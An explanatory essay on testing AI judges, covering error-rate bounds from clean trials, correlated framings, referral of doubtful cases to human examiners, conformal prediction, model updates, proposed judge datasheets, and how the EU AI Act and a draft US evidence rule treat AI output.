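Suppose a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, we can rule out any p that makes the chance less than 5%. The largest p we can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So 300 clean trials support "below 1%", and it takes 3,000 to support "below 0.1%". A single mistake raises the bound to about 4.7/n, which is 1.6% for 300 trials.

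*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) used a bound of this kind in testing whether AI judges invent a preference between two identical answers. Two judges correctly declined to pick a winner in all 102 pairs, which gave an upper limit of 2.9% on their error rate. Another judge picked a winner in two of the 102 pairs, which is an error rate of only 2% but gives an upper limit of about 6%. The study had required evidence of a rate below 5%, so it did not certify that judge.

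The bound assumes that the trials are independent, and different wordings of the same question usually aren't. If a model doesn't know a fact, it will probably fail under most wordings. The formula for panels of judges applies here too. For N questions in m framings, with a within-question correlation of r, the effective number of trials is roughly

n = N × m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The correlation is 0 if failing under one wording doesn't change the chance of failing under the others, and 1 if the model always passes or fails all the wordings together. The table shows the results for 300 questions, a correlation of 0.6 and no failures.

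| Framings of each question | Trials | Count as | Upper limit on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 1,500 | 441 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 6,000 | 484 | 0.6% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 500 | 0.6% |

Someone who treated the 1,500 trials as independent would claim an error rate below 0.2%, less than a third of the correct limit. Supporting that claim would take 1,020 questions, each asked in five framings. Adding framings still helps to find failures, but after the first few it barely lowers the limit.

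Estimating the correlation requires some failures, so a test without any can't provide it. The tester then has to use a figure from a similar test or assume the worst case, in which each question counts once however many times the model answers it. Usami and colleagues take the cautious option and never count repeated calls or reversed orders as independent.

One of their experiments shows why. Llama-3.1-8B picked a winner in all 40 comparisons of two empty answers and all 40 comparisons of two answers made of blank space, but in none of the 40 comparisons of two identical answers in ordinary text. Pooling the results gives an error rate of 67%, but each set of 40 failures came from repeating a single prompt. The judge had failed on two unusual inputs, and a company could reject both before they reach the judge.

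### Framings that nobody tested

No number of trials can rule out failures in framings that the test leaves out. Let b be the upper limit for the tested framings and u the share of real cases that arrive in other framings. If we know nothing about those other cases, the most we can say is

overall error rate ≤ (1 − u) × b + u

With b at 0.7% and u at 2%, the limit is 2.7%. More trials can reduce b but not u. The system could also be wrong about every one of the affected people, which the average doesn't show.

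Drawing test cases at random from real use is the best way to avoid accidentally leaving out kinds of cases. If 2% of students dictate their essays, a random sample of 300 essays has only a 0.2% chance of containing no dictated ones. But it will contain only about six, too few to establish a low error rate for that group. A random sample of last year's essays also can't include a trick that students invent after the marking system is announced.

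Even when a test includes a particular framing or task, the overall result can hide failures on it. Usami and colleagues ran a larger test in which a judge was asked to choose the better of two answers in each of 485 examples. The judge met the overall requirements under both versions of its instructions, but under the stricter version it chose the right answer in only 58 of the 154 examples about following precise instructions (37.7%). Ties counted as failures, so the judge may often have declined to choose rather than chosen wrongly. Either way, the overall pass would have misled a company that wanted the judge to check compliance with precise instructions.

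### Predicting failure and referring cases

A system that sometimes fails can still be useful if it abstains on the cases it is likely to get wrong and a person decides them. This works only if some observable sign identifies those cases before anyone knows the correct answer.

A model's own confidence is the obvious signal of whether its verdict is reliable, but *Jagged Judges* describes problems with three ways of measuring it. Models that state their confidence as a percentage tend to overstate it. Asking the same question repeatedly costs more, and models often repeat their mistakes. The probability a model assigns to its verdict would be useful, but many leading companies no longer reveal it, and it is harder to interpret when the model reasons before answering.

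Disagreement among models is often a better warning, as the nine judges in that study showed, but it can't reveal errors that the models share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the correlation between wordiness ratings and response length was 0.87 for AI judges and 0.44 for people. A group of AI judges could therefore agree that a long, informative answer was wordy when human readers would disagree.

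Inconsistent reasons for a verdict can also be a warning, even when the verdict stays the same. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested four AI judges on whether other models had followed instructions when writing performance reviews and career statements. The judges repeated their yes-or-no verdicts more than 99% of the time. But when they had to count words, the most common reason appeared in as few as 19% of runs, because the judges reported different counts.

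An AI judge checking a 200-word limit might count a 150-word review as 143 words one day and 158 the next. Its verdict would be right both times, but the same judge would be unreliable on a 198-word review. Unstable reasons can therefore reveal a weakness that doesn't yet affect the verdict. Shergadwala, who works for the HR software company Workday, recommends using ordinary software for anything it can check, such as word counts, and AI judges for the rest.

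In this example of referral, the imaginary judge from the first table makes 50 errors on 1,000 essays. The board sends examiners the 200 essays with the most disagreement, which contain 35 of the errors. The judge decides the other 800 and makes 15 errors, so its error rate on the essays it decides falls from 5% to 1.9%. If disagreement were unrelated to errors, the 200 essays would contain only ten errors, and the judge's error rate on the rest would still be 5%.

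The final number of errors depends on how many of the judge's errors the examiners correct. If they see the judge's verdict first and correct 40% of its errors, they will fix 14 of the 35, leaving 36 errors in all. If they mark the essays without seeing the verdict and correct 80%, only 22 errors will remain. Both totals assume they don't change any of the judge's 165 correct verdicts.

An examiner's ordinary error rate isn't enough to predict how many of a judge's errors will slip through. Suppose a judge gets 5% of verdicts wrong, and an examiner who misses 10% of wrong verdicts in general checks them all. The final error rate will be 0.5% if the examiner misses this judge's errors at the usual rate, but 3% if the examiner misses 60% of them. The board has to measure directly how often examiners miss the judge's errors, by giving them cases that the judge got wrong, mixed in with others.

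### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal prediction offers a more formal way to decide which cases to refer. Instead of a single verdict, it gives a set of verdicts that will contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works as follows:

1. Take a set of past cases with known correct verdicts. For each one, compute s = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct verdict.
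2. Sort the n values of s from smallest to largest. For an allowed miss rate of α, find the value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and call it q.
3. For a new case, include every verdict to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 past essays and a miss rate of 10%, q is the 90th smallest value. If q is 0.7, the set includes every verdict with a probability of at least 30%. An essay with an 80% probability of "pass" gets the set {pass}, and the judge can decide it. An essay with a 60% probability of "pass" gets {pass, fail}, so the board refers it to an examiner.

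The method doesn't need the model's probabilities to be accurate. If they are poor, more sets will contain both verdicts and more essays will go to examiners. When a company doesn't reveal probabilities, the share of votes across several wordings can replace them.

However, the guarantee covers all the essays together, so the error rate can be higher among those the judge decides alone. Out of 1,000 essays, it allows about 100 sets to miss the right verdict. A set with both verdicts can't miss, so if half of the sets contain both, all 100 misses will fall among the 500 essays that the judge decides alone, and 20% of those verdicts will be wrong. The board should therefore measure the error rate among the cases it doesn't refer, because that is the rate that affects students.

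The guarantee also holds only if the new and past cases are like random samples from the same pile. A new model, a new kind of student or a popular trick can break it. And the guarantee is an average, so if a tenth of the essays were dictated, a judge could meet it by including the right verdict 95% of the time for typed essays and 45% for dictated ones. Calibrating separately for each group fixes this, provided the board has enough past cases from each.

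### When the model or the service changes

All of this evidence applies to a particular version of a system. Usami and colleagues define a judge as the combination of the model, the prompt template, the marking instructions, the token sampling settings, the software that reads the verdict, and the service that runs the model. If any of these changes, they treat the result as a new judge.

Small updates to a model can have large effects. The table shows the variation index that Elkins and Chun found for two successive OpenAI models.

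| Subject of the dilemmas | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Medicine | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Education | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Business | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Science | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| War | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Law | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Chance could explain the differences for education and law, but it is unlikely to explain the one for finance. GPT-5.2 may simply have rejected both an action and its opposite in the financial dilemmas, but a company that had relied on the older model's results would still have been surprised.

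Replacing an AI judge with a newer version can also improve its accuracy but worsen its bias, or the reverse. Norman and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with the newer GPT-5.4. Accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 75.1% to 81.2%, but bias towards one answer position on MT-Bench also rose, from 5.3 points above an even split to 8.3. For the mini versions of the same models, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 69.6% and the bias fell from 5.0 points to 1.3. A newer version number therefore isn't good evidence that a judge has improved in the way a user needs.

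A service can change without announcement. Usami and colleagues point out that the model name a service reports is only the provider's statement and doesn't verify which weights (the model's internal numbers) are running. The surrounding software matters too. Claude Haiku 4.5 was far less consistent inside an agent program than when Bellibatlu and colleagues ran it directly.

A user can watch for such changes by running a fixed set of cases regularly. If a change affects 5% of verdicts, 60 independent cases have about a 95% chance of including at least one affected verdict, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n bound. If it affects 1%, the user needs 300 cases for the same chance. Verdicts also vary by chance, so the user needs several runs from before the change to know how much variation is normal.

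### A datasheet for AI judges

Makers of electronic components publish datasheets that state how a part behaves and under what conditions. Usami and colleagues apply this idea to AI judges. An earlier version of their paper, cited in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), called the proposal a "psychometric datasheet". The current version keeps the approach but drops the word from the title. *LLJ Cards* (2026) also offers best practices for using AI judges.

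The name "dark current" comes from light sensors, which produce a small signal even in darkness. Similarly, a judge that prefers one of two identical answers is reporting a difference that doesn't exist. The datasheet would report how often this happens, separately for ordinary text and for odd inputs such as empty answers. It would also report how often the judge picks the better of two different answers, how often it declares a tie, how often its reply is unusable, and how serious a particular user considers each mistake.

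Testing a judge only on identical answers is not enough, because a judge that always declares a tie would pass. In the main experiment, two judges compared 102 pairs of answers of similar length, under either neutral or strict instructions. Both judges handled identical answers perfectly under both instructions. When the answers differed, Qwen2.5-32B chose the better one 82.4% of the time under the neutral instructions but only 58.8% under the strict ones, and Qwen3.6-35B fell from 87.3% to 79.4%.

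Unusable replies can also distort a score. In an earlier experiment, a model called gpt-oss chose the better answer 98% of the time under neutral instructions, but more than 1% of its replies were unreadable by software, which exceeded the limit the researchers had set. They withheld judgement on the model rather than quietly dropping those replies.

The proposal is a sensible start, but it leaves out several things an exam board would need. It doesn't measure whether human checkers miss the same cases or how far a student could argue with the judge. The researchers chose their pass thresholds (under 5% for false preferences and at least 75% for choosing the better answer) as working rules, and acknowledge they may not suit other uses. They also haven't tested whether publishing a datasheet leads to better decisions.

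### Whether matching people is enough

People disagree about how good the figures in a datasheet need to be. Some argue that an AI assessor should be acceptable once it makes no more errors than the people it would replace. They say that demanding more would leave the public with the worse system, because human assessors make many errors.

Human inconsistency is well documented. Ofqual estimated in 2018 that a student's chance of receiving the grade a senior examiner's marks would have given ranged from 96% for a mathematics qualification to 52% for one in English language and literature. The two NeurIPS committees that assessed the same papers disagreed on 23% of them. In Posner and Saran's simulated appeal, sympathy for the defendant swayed the federal judges but not GPT-4o. One can fairly ask why an AI system should have to be perfectly consistent when no human assessor is.

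On the other view, the same error rate can do more harm when all the errors come from one model. Thousands of examiners have different quirks, so a student who is unlucky with one may do better with another. Suppose 5% of 100,000 good students, or 5,000, wrongly fail an exam. If those 5,000 retake it with different examiners whose errors are independent, about 250 will wrongly fail again. If one model grades both attempts and marks down the way those students write, all 5,000 may fail again. The same model may also sort job applications, so it could wrongly reject those students there too.

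Human errors are also more familiar. Schools are used to tired examiners and unclear handwriting, but they may not think to check whether a colon or a numbered list changes a model's mark. Once somebody finds a phrase that sways a model, everyone can use it, whereas a student who learns how to please one examiner doesn't gain the same advantage with all the others.

But human errors are often shared too, such as a common prejudice against a dialect, and they are difficult to correct in thousands of people. If a board finds a consistent bias in a model, it may be able to remove it everywhere at once. It can also test the model on thousands of essays before the exam, whereas no examiner would agree to be tested on that many. Repeated errors are therefore worse while they go unnoticed, but easier to find and correct if the board checks for them.

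The disagreement therefore depends largely on how strongly an AI assessor's errors cluster on the same people, compared with human errors, and on whether anyone would notice. Few comparisons of people and models measure either. Until they do, I think an equal average error rate is a reasonable minimum but not enough. The board should also show that no identifiable group does much worse under the model, and that a student who appeals gets a judgement that doesn't repeat the first one's errors.

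A fair comparison between AI and human assessors also has to cover the whole systems they work in. Exam boards in England slip essays with agreed marks into examiners' work to catch examiners who drift from the standard. Courts send appeals to different judges, and hospitals often have two radiologists read a mammogram. These safeguards work because the second assessor can notice what the first one missed. If an exam board uses the same model for both first marking and appeals, it may get the accuracy of a single examiner but lose most of the protection that appeals provided.

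### What the rules require in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest legal requirements. It sets stricter rules for "high-risk" uses, which according to Euronews (2025) include evaluating school exams, analysing CVs and assessing loan applications. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites delays in preparing the technical standards that companies would use to comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's own list, such as exams, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

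Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The system's instructions must state its accuracy and how the company measured it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people, which could cover dependence on framing. But the article sets no error rate and doesn't require results for each framing, so a company could state a single average. Elkins and Chun note that neither the Act nor NIST's risk framework prescribes a way to test sensitivity to framing. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) aims to help those who write the missing standards connect the Act's legal terms with technical research.

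Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice unexpected behaviour and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between the companies that supply a system and the organisations that use it. Someone who is aware of a bias may still be unable to resist it. An examiner could understand automation bias and still correct only 40% of the AI judge's errors, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many are corrected.

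The United States has no federal rule of evidence specifically for AI output. If an expert witness relies on an AI system, the existing Rule 702 requires the expert's methods to be reliable. But the rule may not apply when a party presents the output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) gives the example of a witness who only pressed the button on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works.

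The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap by holding such output to the standards for expert testimony. After mixed public comments, it decided in May 2026 not to advance the proposal and revised it for further study. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence reliably, but other proof could be enough in exceptional circumstances. A party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

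The draft's explanatory note comes closer than the AI Act to describing what should be known about failures. It tells courts to consider whether the system was tested in circumstances similar enough to the case, whether independent evaluators have examined it, and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output. Studies showing a low error rate could support admitting the output. The note also suggests that an opponent might challenge the output by showing "prior inconsistencies". A lawyer could do that by rewording the question and showing the court that the answer changed.

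None of this is law, and it may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version would need more than three years to take effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

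The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has proposed a different solution, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Hearsay rules generally stop witnesses from testifying about what another person told them, and Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to what an AI system "told" them. Some AI evidence would still be admissible, as some hearsay is. The committee had thought hearsay law a poor fit, since its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker, which can't be done with an AI system. Neither approach would deal with a court judge who privately asks a chatbot what a phrase means, because both cover evidence that the parties present.

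Educational testing has the most detailed requirements, although they are professional standards rather than law. Three professional associations published the main American set, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, in 2014, well before chatbots could mark essays. Under these standards, test publishers should give evidence for each intended use of a score, report how consistently raters mark when scoring involves judgement, and tell users whether scores remain comparable after a test changes. Decisions with a major effect on a student should also be based on more than a single test score.

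When a test sorts people into categories such as pass and fail, its publisher should estimate what percentage would get the same result if the procedure were repeated. With an AI judge, a board could reword the marking instructions for the second run. The percentage of students whose result changed would give the judge's flip rate in a form that students and parents could understand. A board could publish this now, alongside the error rate, without waiting for the EU's deadlines or an American rule.
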